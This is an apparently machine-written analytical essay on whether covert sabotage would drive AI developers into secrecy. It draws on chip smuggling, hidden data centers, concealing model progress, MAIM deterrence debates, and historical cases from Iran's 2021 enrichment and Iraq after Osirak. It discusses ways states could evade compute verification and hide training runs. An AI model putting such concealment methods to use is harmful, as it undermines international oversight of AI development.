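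Smugglers also hide where chips have gone. Gregory Allen's *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives describes eight networks that were moving H100s into China in 2024, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. At about $30,000 a chip, one such network could supply more than 3,000 chips. When smugglers learned that inspectors were coming, some copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China onto other machines.

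Staff may be the weakest point in any attempt to hide a program. A large project needs builders, electricians, suppliers and researchers, and any of them can talk. Scher and Thiergart consider spies, leaks and whistleblowers a highly feasible way to detect secret projects, and one that could be used within a year. ByteDance could not keep even the news of an intern's tampering off Chinese social media. But smaller sites have fewer employees who could leak, and Dean says automation could reduce the number with access to a developer's main secrets to about 100.

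### What the estimates assume

Most published estimates of detection are about states that cheat on an international agreement. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to regulate AI together. According to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group thinks the two countries could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, mostly because giant data centers are hard to hide and chipmakers keep customer records.

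A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a more detailed estimate. If China started diverting chips a year before the agreement, it could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The range is an 80 percent confidence interval, and the group says its members' intuitions differed. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so China could hide roughly 200,000 to 2.8 million of them, which would be a very large cluster by the standards of recent years.

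Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) think that even inspectors would struggle to find data centers that are underwater or otherwise well hidden. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could train on 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea only under demanding conditions, and that a site in a mine or an excavated cavity would be much easier to maintain. In *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, considers it highly unlikely that training split among many small sites could stay secret under the agreement it proposes.

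After covert sabotage there would probably be no such agreement, so no auditors would be counting chips and no manufacturer would have to show its records to a rival. That makes hiding easier than these estimates suggest. But the saboteur has already found the project once. To hide, the developer has to move chips whose owner and number the saboteur may know, or buy new ones and build a second site while the saboteur is watching for it. A site that is secret from the start has a much better chance of staying hidden.

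Stargate UAE shows how little protection an undisclosed address gives. In April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video with a map that claimed to show the site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location was not publicly known, but two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the map was correct, The Straits Times reported. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, outside Abu Dhabi, which hosts American troops. It is unclear whether Iran found it through satellite images, an informant, a careless contractor or some other means. The UAE had announced the project and was building a gigawatt of computing power in flat desert, so it was not seriously trying to hide the site. The video was an open threat in wartime, but a covert saboteur also has to find the target, and if Iran could find this one, the United States or China could presumably find a similar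 site.

### Hiding progress at a known address

A rival can use satellites to find a data center's cooling fans, but not to determine whether the chips behind them are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A sabotaged developer could therefore leave its machines where they are and conceal its progress by no longer publishing research, keeping its best models for internal use, and telling fewer employees what the others are working on. These measures take days, rather than the years needed to build a tunnel. But the developer would lose revenue if it normally sells access to its best models, and it would find it harder to recruit researchers who want to publish.

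Better algorithms make this kind of concealment more effective. Improved methods of designing or training a model let a developer reach the same performance with less computing, and satellite images and chip sales don't reveal the improvement. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, according to RAND's study of algorithmic insights. At that rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need 12,500 in two years to reach the same result in the same time.

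Koopmanschap and Barten expect this trend to make secret projects harder to find, because the compute needed for dangerous capabilities will fit into smaller and smaller sites. Alexander warns that states that distrust each other will be unable to reach agreements once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, since anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

Even today, a large training run could fit in a hidden site. An H100 performs just under 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically get about 40 percent of that. At that rate, a cluster of 30,000 would need a little over three months for 10²⁶ operations, more than twice what the largest Llama 3 model took. A total of 30,000 chips is within the range that Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out. But researchers also need compute for the many experiments that lead to better methods. A hidden project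 could probably train one strong model from methods it already had, but it would find it much harder to keep pace with an open competitor that had a hundred times as many chips for experiments. Alexander reports a similar conclusion from the *AI 2040* team, which calculated that a project with the missing 1.5 percent of compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That calculation assumes that the agreement also holds back the algorithms available to the cheats, which would not be true in an unrestrained race.

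### Can rivals see enough for deterrence?

MAIM requires each side to notice when the other is getting close to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, doubts that either side could. He thinks compute, chips and data centers are poor guides to progress because a new algorithm or a more efficient way of learning from data may matter more. Progress may also come too suddenly for spies to report it in time, and the work may be spread over more laboratories and sites than they can watch. The spying itself can cause a crisis, since an agent monitoring a project looks much like one stealing from it.

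A state may miss a rival's breakthrough, or it may see the rival stockpiling chips for a harmless cloud service, mistake this for a threat, and sabotage it. Arnold expects both sides to adopt extreme secrecy, and perhaps to spread false information that makes them look weaker than they are, since a project that appears to be behind is less likely to attract saboteurs.

His main example is DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model surprised American officials and investors in January 2025. The case shows that observers can misjudge a rival, but it is weak evidence about secrecy, because DeepSeek had publicly released a preview of its reasoning model in November 2024 and a detailed technical report on the underlying model in December. Still, if a company that publishes its methods can cause such surprise, one that stops publishing after discovering saboteurs should be even harder to follow.

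MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis that does not speak for the whole institute, sets out seven conditions for deterrence:

1. The rival cannot do the forbidden thing without crossing a red line.
2. The state making the threat can monitor that line.
3. It can communicate the line clearly.
4. The rival believes that it is able to carry out the threat.
5. The rival believes that it is willing to.
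6. The threatened cost outweighs what the rival would gain.
7. The rival takes costs and benefits into account.

Concealment directly undermines the second condition. It also undermines the fourth, because a saboteur has to find a system before breaking it. Abecassis thinks both conditions are already hard for MAIM to meet. If the red line is fully automated AI research, the rival may be very close to a decisive advantage by the time it crosses it, and it can approach in steps so small that none seems to justify an attack. An earlier line is no easier to draw, because a model trained to be good at programming will usually also be better at AI research, and developers cannot predict how capable their next model will be.

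Abecassis also considers the proposal circular. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a violation that it needs the inspections to detect. It would have to threaten something else the rival values, which amounts to blackmail. Abecassis would rather draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or at large concentrations of compute. Both are easier to observe, but a limit on compute would have to fall as algorithms improve, until it covered sites too small to find.

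Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, states may attack early or by mistake because they cannot see clearly what their rivals are doing. They expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to notice and respond. They also think that red lines do not have to be precise. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack would provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has launched one to find out. A state could start with vague warnings, clarify them in talks, and if necessary use minor sabotage to show that a rival has gone too far. Over time, they argue, the threat of disruption would give governments a reason to accept inspections that they would otherwise refuse.

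Their first point is right, but it leaves open whether sabotage makes the problem worse. A state can use minor sabotage to send a message, but the target also learns that someone has been inside its systems, which is a good reason to restrict access and stop publishing. The inspections that Hendrycks and Khoja hope for would then face the objection Iran raises. An inspector who can confirm that a developer is not automating its research will also learn how its clusters are laid out and what software they run, and the state that sent the inspector may have sabotaged the developer's last training run.

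Iran's record suggests that covert sabotage may leave more room for later transparency than bombing does. After the covert attack on Karaj, diplomatic pressure got Iran to agree to new cameras within six months. Seventeen months after the open attacks of June 2025, inspectors were still waiting to enter the bombed sites. At Karaj, however, a neutral agency was already in place and was asking for only four cameras.

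## Iran's move to 60 percent enrichment in 2021

Iran made its best-known response to covert sabotage openly. On April 11, 2021, ten weeks before the attack on Karaj, saboteurs cut the power to the underground enrichment halls at Natanz. Two days later Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, and four days after that IAEA inspectors confirmed that production had begun. The dates alone don't establish that sabotage makes a target speed up, although this is the obvious case to cite for that view. Iran's main enrichment plant produced less in the weeks after the attack, and the country's supreme leader had talked of 60 percent enrichment seven weeks before it.

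### The law that came first

The nuclear agreement of 2015 limited Iran to enriching uranium to 3.67 percent. Donald Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and brought back sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for another year and then began to exceed them step by step, hoping to push the other signatories into saving the agreement. In July 2019 it started enriching to almost 5 percent. It stayed at that level for 18 months, even though an explosion wrecked its centrifuge assembly building in July 2020.

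On November 27, 2020, assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist whom Israel accused of running a secret weapons program. Four days later Iran's parliament passed a law ordering a rapid expansion of enrichment. Of the 260 members present, 251 voted for it, and the Guardian Council, which vets legislation, approved it the next day. *Iranian Parliament Bill on Nuclear Program*, a translation by the National Iranian American Council, shows that the law required Iran to start producing at least 120 kilograms of 20 percent uranium a year immediately and to increase its monthly output of enriched uranium by at least 500 kilograms. Iran also had to be running 1,000 IR-2m and 164 IR-6 centrifuges within three months, and 1,000 IR-6s within a year. Both models are much more productive than the older IR-1. A vague clause also told the atomic energy organization to meet any peaceful demand for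 uranium enriched above 20 percent.

Work on the law began before Fakhrizadeh was killed, so it did not originate as revenge. Rome (2023), in *Iran's Misunderstood Nuclear Law*, found from parliament's legislative history that the bill had been in the works since June 2020 and that members had approved a draft in early November, weeks before the killing. He thinks that part of the leadership wanted to press the winner of the American election into rejoining the 2015 agreement quickly, and that the killing only sped up the vote. The Arms Control Association's *Iran Passes Nuclear Law* also describes the killing as likely to have sped up the law's passage. Iran's official explanation, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication dated 29 January 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021), mentions both the killing and the earlier sabotage at Natanz but names the American withdrawal as the root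 cause. Iran had a motive to stress sanctions because it wanted them lifted, but the legislative record supports its explanation.

President Hassan Rouhani opposed the law but promised to apply it, and on January 4, 2021, Iran began enriching to 20 percent. By late February it was doing so faster than the law required, according to The Iran Primer (2021), a website of the United States Institute of Peace. On February 22 the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, told a clerical assembly that Iran would not stop at 20 percent and "may even increase enrichment to 60%" if the country needed it. He gave nuclear propulsion as an example of such a need, according to Iran Watch's *Iran to Increase Uranium Enrichment to 60% If Needed* (2021).

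In early April Iran and the United States began indirect talks in Vienna on restoring the 2015 agreement. On April 10 Rouhani ordered engineers to start feeding uranium into a cascade of 164 IR-6 centrifuges at Natanz, as the law required. The attack came early the next morning. It did major damage to the underground halls' electricity supply and emergency backup, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021). Losing both at once is dangerous because centrifuges vibrate violently at certain speeds as they slow down, and operators cannot control them without power. Israeli public radio attributed the damage to a Mossad cyberattack, while most later accounts describe an explosion. Israel did not formally comment.

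### A quick announcement and slow construction

On April 12, Foreign Minister Mohammad Javad Zarif wrote to the UN secretary-general that Iran would replace every damaged centrifuge with a more advanced one. In the letter, which the Iran Primer published, he said that Iran's steps away from the 2015 agreement would now take "a significant upward leap", but that Iran would end them once the United States had lifted its sanctions. The next day, Iran notified the IAEA that it planned to enrich uranium to 60 percent. Abbas Araghchi, its chief negotiator in Vienna, promised another 1,000 centrifuges with 50 percent more capacity, according to Crisis Group.

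On April 17, the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), one of a series of short updates to the agency's board, confirmed that Iran was feeding uranium enriched to less than 5 percent into two cascades of advanced centrifuges. Iran declared that the product had reached 55.3 percent. Samples that inspectors took five days later showed enrichment of up to 63 percent.

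Iran could move this fast because it had nothing to build. The two cascades were in an above-ground pilot plant that the attack seems to have spared. One of them had 164 IR-6 machines, so it was probably the cascade that Rouhani had started on April 10. The feed came from a stock that Iran had been accumulating for years. The attack helped Iran's engineers get permission to use the machines and uranium they already had.

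Iran was much slower to add centrifuges. On April 14 it told the IAEA that it would install another 1,024 at the main plant. That number matches Araghchi's promise, but these were IR-1s, its oldest model. A few days later it announced four more cascades of the advanced IR-4, or about 700 machines, according to the IAEA. The IAEA found that Iran had not started installing any of them by August 25. Rouhani had also said that Iran would answer the attack by replacing IR-1s with IR-6s, but the repaired halls had the same numbers of IR-1 and IR-2m cascades as before, and still no IR-6s.

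Iran eventually went far beyond the promise. By late May 2025 the main plant had all six of the additional IR-1 cascades and 65 cascades of advanced machines, up from eight in April 2021, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). At 174 machines per cascade, that is roughly 11,000 advanced centrifuges. Not all of them can be attributed to the sabotage, because the December law had already called for 2,000 before the attack on the power supply.

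### Why 60 percent matters

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Why is Iran producing 60 per cent-enriched uranium?* (2021) explained that nobody could make a useful nuclear explosive from uranium enriched to 60 percent, and that Iran had no other realistic use for it. It matters because enriching it further to 90 percent takes little work.

The separative work needed to go from 60 to 90 percent is the value of the product and leftovers minus the value of the feed. Suppose a plant makes one kilogram of 90 percent uranium from 60 percent uranium and strips the leftovers down to the natural level of 0.711 percent, so that it can reuse them as ordinary feed. To balance the uranium-235, it needs 1.506 kilograms of feed and has 0.506 kilograms left over. The work is 1.758 + 0.506 × 4.869 − 1.506 × 0.081, or about 4.1 of the 193 units needed to make the same kilogram from natural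 uranium with waste at 0.3 percent.

The table repeats the calculation for each level and scales it up to one bomb, which takes 27.8 kilograms of 90 percent uranium by the IAEA's benchmark. The last column divides the remaining work by Iran's total capacity in August 2021. In *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*, Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2021) estimated that capacity at 11,700 units a year.

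| Starting material | Amount needed for one bomb | Work already done | Work left (units) | Time at full capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 6,060 kg | 0 | 5,360 | 167 days |
| 5 percent | 578 kg | 78 percent | 1,197 | 37 days |
| 20 percent | 129 kg | 92 percent | 433 | 13 days |
| 60 percent | 42 kg | 98 percent | 114 | 4 days |

These times are lower limits because they assume perfectly efficient cascades, no time lost in rearranging them, and enough starting material, which Iran did not have in August 2021 at either of the two higher levels. Albright and colleagues estimated the worst case at that date as about a month. The work required also depends somewhat on how far the leftovers are stripped. If operators save time by stripping them only to 20 percent, the last step takes 2.2 units per kilogram instead of 4.1 but uses 1.75 kilograms of feed instead of 1.5. Under either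 assumption, nearly all the work is done below 60 percent.

By the same measure, Iran's first 60 percent uranium was almost negligible. On May 22 Iran had 2.4 kilograms of it, about 6 percent of what a bomb would need. Making that much from natural uranium takes about 300 units of enrichment work. Iran also held 1,773 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 5 percent, which represented up to 12,800 units. In the spring of 2021 Iran was close to a bomb mainly because of the uranium it had enriched before the attack.

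Iran also showed little interest in making more. On April 16 Ali Akbar Salehi, still head of the atomic energy organization, announced that production was running at 9 grams an hour and that Iran meant to cut this to 5 grams so that it could also make 20 percent uranium. The IAEA reported that, by Iran's account, it went from two cascades to one on April 18, the day after inspectors had confirmed that 60 percent enrichment had begun. Over the first five weeks the stock grew by less than 3 grams an hour. SIPRI inferred that Iran cared more about demonstrating the ability than about having the material, and read the step as a message that Iran had gone as far as it could without making weapons-grade uranium.

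### Less uranium at a higher level

Iran's total stock of enriched uranium grew by 524.9 kilograms between November 2020 and February 2021. The IAEA estimated that it grew by another 273.2 kilograms, to 3,241 kilograms, in the next period, which ended on May 22 and included the attack. This three-month increase was smaller than the amount the December law required Iran to add each month.

Punja (2021), in *IAEA estimates Iran's enriched uranium stockpile despite challenges*, gives two likely reasons for the drop: the damage to the centrifuges and the use of low-enriched uranium as feed for higher levels. The second can explain only a small part of it. Feeding 5 percent uranium into a cascade does not remove it from the total if the leftovers are still slightly enriched, as most were. The agency excluded only about 45 kilograms of gas, containing 30 kilograms of uranium, because its enrichment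 had fallen almost to the natural level. That leaves some 220 kilograms of the drop to be explained by the sabotage and ordinary variation.

The stock's growth varied considerably even in quarters with no attack on the enrichment halls. According to the Arms Control Association, the stock grew by 533 kilograms in one such quarter of 2020 and 338 in the next. But the April attack came more than halfway through the period, so growth must have fallen steeply afterwards. If Iran had kept up its winter pace until April 11, it would have added almost nothing in the following six weeks.

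Inspectors' counts of the cascades at the main plant point to the same conclusion.

| | Installed, all three dates | In use, May 24 | In use, August 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1 cascades | 30 | 15 | 29 |
| IR-2m cascades | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| IR-4 cascades | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In March Iran had started up three new cascades of advanced machines at this plant. After the attack, the number of installed cascades did not change for at least four months, based on counts for April 21, May 24 and August 25. The sabotage therefore appears to have halted an expansion as well as interrupting production, perhaps because machines meant for new cascades were used to replace broken ones.

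Nobody outside Iran knows how many centrifuges broke. Araghchi spoke of about 60, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Albright and colleagues think Iran had to replace at least half of those installed, which would be more than 3,000. The cascade counts support the higher figure, though a cascade can stand idle because it has no power. Records of withdrawals from a monitored store of spare centrifuges would have settled the question, but Iran had stopped sharing them in February.

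Israeli press reports had predicted a setback of at least nine months. Iran had almost recovered after four and a half months, judging by the number of cascades in use, because it had plenty of spares. The lost production was modest too. Growth in the enriched uranium stockpile fell short by 252 kilograms. Even if all of that would have been uranium enriched to 5 percent, producing it would have taken about 1,800 units of enrichment work, a third of what one bomb requires.

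Over the summer the total stock shrank by 800 kilograms even though the plant was recovering, because Iran had begun to use its large store of 2 percent uranium as feed, which turns many kilograms of barely enriched uranium into fewer kilograms at a higher level. Production of 5 percent uranium rose from 2.4 to 5.3 kilograms a day. Changes in the total stock therefore reflected the program's slowdown in the spring but hid its acceleration in the summer.

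The attack reduced the program's scale for some months but made it more ambitious. The damage barely hindered enrichment to 60 percent, which at this pace needed only one or two of Iran's cascades, in a building that the saboteurs had not damaged.

### How 2.4 kilograms became 440.9

| Date | Uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent | Average growth since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| May 22, 2021 | 2.4 kg | 2 kg a month (from April 17) |
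| August 30, 2021 | 10 kg | 2 kg a month |
| February 8, 2025 | 274.8 kg | 6 kg a month |
| May 17, 2025 | 408.6 kg | 42 kg a month |
| June 13, 2025 | 440.9 kg | 36 kg a month |

At its summer 2021 pace, Iran would have needed until the end of 2022 to produce enough 60 percent enriched uranium for one bomb. In August 2021 it began using a second cascade to enrich uranium to 60 percent, which a Reuters report carried by Rappler described as an acceleration. But the stock became large only because of two later decisions at Fordow.

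In late November 2022 Iran began enriching to 60 percent at Fordow as well. By May 2025 Fordow had produced 432 kilograms of uranium gas at that level, against 236 kilograms at the Natanz pilot plant, so nearly two-thirds of the output came from a site that the 2021 attack had not touched. On December 5, 2024, Iran started to feed two IR-6 cascades at Fordow with 20 percent uranium instead of 5 percent. If the leftovers contain about 2 percent uranium-235 with the 5 percent feed and 3 percent with the 20 percent feed, the separative work needed for a kilogram of 60 percent uranium falls from 17 units to 5, and the same machines can make roughly three and a half times as much. Fordow's output rose to more than 34 kilograms a month.

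Iran drew on its stock of 20 percent uranium to make 60 percent uranium, and the stock fell from 607 kilograms in February 2025 to 184 in mid-June. At that rate it would have run out in about two months. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (September 2025), Iran told the agency on June 12, the day before Israel began bombing, that it intended to make more 20 percent uranium at Fordow. By then it had 440.9 kilograms of 60 percent uranium, which inspectors have been unable to verify since.

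The IAEA's board censured Iran on November 17, 2022, and again on November 21, 2024, and each time Iran stepped up production of 60 percent uranium at Fordow within about two weeks. Iran slowed its production to about 3 kilograms a month from June to November 2023, during an attempt to reduce tensions with the United States, but was back at 9 kilograms a month by the end of the year, Israel National News reported. Iran seems to have used the pace of 60 percent enrichment as a diplomatic signal, but after 2021 it rarely did so in response to sabotage.

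### Cause or pretext

Within a week, Iranian officials offered several explanations for the step that are hard to reconcile. IRNA's *60% enrichment, response to enemy's evils* (2021) quotes Rouhani telling his cabinet on April 14 that it was a response to the attack: "we cut one hand with IR6 and the other with 60% enrichment." He added that the enemy wanted Iran to negotiate with empty hands, but that it would come to the talks with full hands. A day earlier, in IRNA's *Iran to Start 60% Enrichment Tonight* (2021), the atomic energy organization's spokesman had said that the December law obliged it to act. Araghchi cited the production of medical isotopes. Iran's envoy to the IAEA gave both medicine and the attack as reasons, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran begins enriching uranium to 60%*.

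The medical explanation is the easiest to dismiss. In February, Khamenei had cited nuclear propulsion to justify the same figure. France, Germany and Britain said Iran had no credible civilian need for uranium enriched to this level, and Iran's later conduct supports their view. By May 2025 it had put 1.6 kilograms into targets for irradiation in its research reactor, the usual way to make medical isotopes. It was keeping more than 400 kilograms as gas, the form needed for further enrichment. The legal explanation is only slightly better. Rome calls the connection between the law and the move to 60 percent tenuous, and notes that the government ignored other parts of the law when they were inconvenient.

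The remaining explanations are the sabotage and the negotiations. On one reading, Iran would have stayed at 20 percent without the sabotage. The timing supports this, because the government was one week into talks that both sides were describing as constructive and had no other obvious reason to choose that Tuesday. Rome, who is otherwise skeptical of simple causal explanations of Iran's program, calls the move retaliation for the attack. The Oman Observer's *Iran says 60% enrichment meant to show N-prowess, is reversible* (2021) reports that the government's spokesman did too, saying on April 20 that Iran had demonstrated its technical ability to respond to sabotage.

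But on other occasions, sabotage was neither necessary nor, by itself, enough to make Iran escalate. After an explosion in July 2020 destroyed a building it badly needed, Iran dug a tunnel and kept enriching to 5 percent. It did not go above 60 percent after the attack on Karaj in June 2021. It did add the second cascade seven weeks later, but when Reuters reported this, Iran's foreign ministry talked about sanctions and did not mention Karaj. Iran has also escalated without any new sabotage, as in July 2019 and at Fordow in 2022 and 2024.

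The sabotage may only have given Iran a respectable excuse to do what it already wanted to do. Iran had the machines and a law with a vague clause it could use, and its supreme leader had already named the 60 percent figure. An extra violation also gave Iran something to offer to give up in the Vienna talks. Its officials repeatedly called the measure reversible, which fits a bargaining chip far better than a medical program.

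Iran did little with its excuse, which counts against this reading. It cut production of 60 percent uranium within a day or so of starting and then made about 2 kilograms a month, which is hardly what a government would do if it had been waiting for an opportunity to accumulate the material. Iran may have wanted only to establish a precedent, so that nobody would be shocked when it made more later, and that is roughly how things turned out. But this explanation assumes that Rouhani had a long-range plan that his successors carried out, when he was trying to restore the 2015 agreement before he left office in August. Iran produced all but about 10 kilograms of the stock after he left.

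The evidence best fits the third possibility, that the attack brought forward a step Iran had prepared and might have taken anyway. This explains why the response was so quick and so small, and why Iran chose exactly the level Khamenei had mentioned in February. The attack also reduced the political risk of the decision. Rouhani could present it abroad as self-defense and at home as proof that he was not weak. The United States and the European governments protested, but they kept negotiating.

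How much sooner Iran went to 60 percent because of the attack is harder to judge, because it depends on the Vienna talks. Had they succeeded that summer, Iran might never have taken the step without the attack, and the sabotage would then have caused the move as well as affecting its timing. Since the talks failed, Iran would probably have reached 60 percent within a year or two anyway, given the pressure of the law and Iran's habit of answering each dispute with a further step. If the attack helped to wreck the talks, as Zarif said Israel intended, it did more than bring the step forward. But the negotiations continued for well over a year afterwards and ran into many other disagreements.

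The saboteurs' responsibility for the 440.9 kilograms is less direct still. It is easier for a government to make more of a material than to start making it, and the attack helped lead Iran to start enriching to 60 percent in 2021. Iran could later answer a censure vote by increasing production, since it had working cascades and eventually four years of practice. But it had to decide on each increase, and in 2023 it decided to slow production instead.

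## Iraq after Osirak and other sabotaged programs

Iraq is the other country writers usually cite to show that attacking a weapons program speeds it up, but it hardly reacted to covert sabotage. Saboteurs, probably Israeli, began attacking its Osirak reactor project in 1979. Iraq began a secret enrichment program after Israel bombed the reactor in 1981, and eventually had about 7,000 people working on it and related nuclear projects.

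### The covert attacks of 1979 and 1980

Iraq bought Osirak, a research reactor, from France in 1976. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for nuclear bombs. When uranium-238 absorbs neutrons inside a reactor, some of it turns into plutonium, which chemists can separate out.

On April 6, 1979, an explosion damaged the reactor's core while it awaited shipment in a warehouse at La Seyne-sur-Mer, on the French Mediterranean coast. According to the *Iraq Nuclear Chronology* (2009), published by the American nonprofit NTI, environmentalists claimed responsibility but the French authorities suspected the Mossad. France told Iraq that a replacement would take at least two years, so Iraq accepted the damaged core, which had hairline cracks.

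In June 1980 someone murdered Yehia al-Meshad, an Egyptian nuclear scientist working for Iraq, in a Paris hotel room. Many people assumed the Mossad was responsible. Iraq had sent al-Meshad to resist a French proposal to replace the Osirak reactor's bomb-grade fuel with "caramel", a fuel enriched to less than 10 percent. Iraq kept refusing caramel after his death, and France shipped about 12 kilograms of uranium enriched to 93 percent that year, according to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (2005).

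Reiter, an American political scientist, adds that Israeli agents may have killed two Iraqi engineers, and that Israel filed a false patent on laser technology to mislead Arab researchers. Iraq did spend millions of dollars on enriching uranium with lasers in the late 1970s and got nothing for it. But it had started that work by 1975, so the patent at most prolonged the effort.

Only one sign suggests that Iraq sped up after the first attack. In December 1979, eight months after the explosion in France, Saddam Hussein reportedly ordered his scientists to build a bomb in defiance of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Reiter connects the order with the Iranian revolution, and NTI connects it with the storming of the American embassy in Tehran a month earlier. Either is a more likely cause than the cracked reactor core. It is uncertain whether Saddam gave the order, because the account comes from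 the memoirs of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist whom several former colleagues and inspectors have accused of exaggerating.

That same month Saddam jailed his nuclear program's two leading scientists, which harmed the program more than the saboteurs had. Hussein al-Shahristani had objected to the bomb, and Jafar Dhia Jafar had spoken up for al-Shahristani.

Iraq kept building the reactor above ground at Tuwaitha, its known nuclear center near Baghdad, with French technicians on site. It did not bury, move or hide the reactor. *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* (Fields, 2025) calls the explosion in France only a partial success. Chatham House's *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran’s nuclear programme* (2024) argues that Israel turned to an air raid because its covert measures had not gone far enough.

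### The bombing and the secret program

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor in less than two minutes. The reactor had not yet started operating, and its fuel, which was stored elsewhere, survived. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician, and Israel publicly claimed responsibility.

Iraq responded within months. In July Saddam said the next reactor would be underground. In September he let Jafar out of prison and, by Jafar's account, told him Iraq needed a weapon to deter Israel. By the end of the year Iraq had decided to enrich uranium in secret and had set up an organization under Jafar to do it. It stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, partly on Jafar's advice, because leaving would have revealed its intentions. According to Reiter, the KGB taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their plants and to build walls that would blow out in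 an explosion and leave the frame standing.

*Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright 1997, revised 2002) draws on Albright's work with the inspectors who dismantled the program after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraqi scientists had been looking at enrichment before the Osirak bombing, but Jafar told inspectors that the attack was a good catalyst and that the program could not have gone ahead without it.

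Iraq chose electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used for the Hiroshima bomb, as its main enrichment method. Magnets bend a beam of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter ones follow a tighter curve, so a collector can catch them separately. The method is expensive and slow, but it suited Iraq, which could no longer count on a foreign supplier. Iraq could build the first machines itself, much of the science was public, and the main equipment was not on export control lists.

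Iraq did some of this work at Tuwaitha, where inspectors still came to check the fuel that France had delivered. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* calls the size of the electromagnetic program the biggest shock of the postwar inspections. But Iraq had not kept everything secret. In March 1989 the Los Angeles Times carried a report that Israeli sources knew of a secret warhead program, begun after the raid, that was using enriched uranium left over from the reactor.

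### How much the program grew

Reiter writes that after the attack the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion, citing Jafar's memoirs and a television interview with Hamza. Other evidence supports the later staff figure. The CIA told Congress in 1993 that Iraq probably still had more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians, and an NTI fact sheet estimates about 7,000 people at the peak in the late 1980s. However, the fact sheet's total includes everyone employed by Iraq's atomic energy commission and its secret program, so comparing it with 400 scientists probably exaggerates the growth.

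The budget is much less certain. The same fact sheet puts spending on enrichment at $5 billion to $10 billion, while Albright says only that it was more than $1 billion.

Most of this growth came years after the bombing. Iraq signed the contract for its first large enrichment plant in 1987 and, by its own account, did not formally decide to build weapons until 1988. Between the bombing and that decision, it fought most of an eight-year war with Iran, which gave it another reason to want a bomb. The attack better explains the start of a secret program in 1981 than its size by 1990.

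Iraq's enrichment program had produced little by the Gulf War. According to NTI, it had made 640 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 7.2 percent and another 685 grams enriched to 3 percent. Together these contained about 67 grams of uranium-235, less than 0.3 percent of the IAEA's benchmark for one bomb. Iraq also had one working centrifuge. Jafar thought a plant of 1,000 centrifuges would have been ready in 1993 or 1994, and Albright has estimated that Iraq could have had enough uranium for two bombs by 1995.

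In August 1990, after invading Kuwait, Iraq also ordered a crash program to turn the fuel from its research reactors, including the 12 kilograms from France, into a single bomb within six months. The program was several months behind schedule when American bombing stopped it in January 1991. The 1981 raid had destroyed the reactor but not the fuel that later brought Iraq closest to a weapon.

### Did the bombing buy decisive time?

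Defenders of the raid usually argue that Iraq had no nuclear weapons when it fought the United States and its allies in 1991. Jeremy Tamsett, who made the most careful version of this case in 2004, argued that the bombing forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enrichment, and that enrichment proved too hard for it.

This depends on how much plutonium Osirak could have made. The estimates Reiter collects range from 1 kilogram a year (the CIA) through 2 (Iraq), 4 (France) and 8 (Israel) to 25 (Tamsett). If an advanced bomb design takes about 5 kilograms, Iraq would have needed five years by the CIA's figure and ten weeks by Tamsett's. Reiter considers the high figures unrealistic and doubts that Iraq could have made even small amounts unnoticed. Making enough for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool some 1,200 times, in front of French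 technicians. It would also have used so much fuel that France would have noticed and stopped supplying it. He argues that even with the plutonium, Iraq could not have finished a bomb by 1991, because its engineers had not worked out how to design one.

He may trust the French safeguards too much. The contract guaranteed the technicians access only until 1989, and a year later Saddam was willing to seize fuel under IAEA safeguards. With a working reactor, Saddam might also have had some plutonium to seize. But he would still have needed a plant to separate it and a working bomb design, so the argument about design still largely holds.

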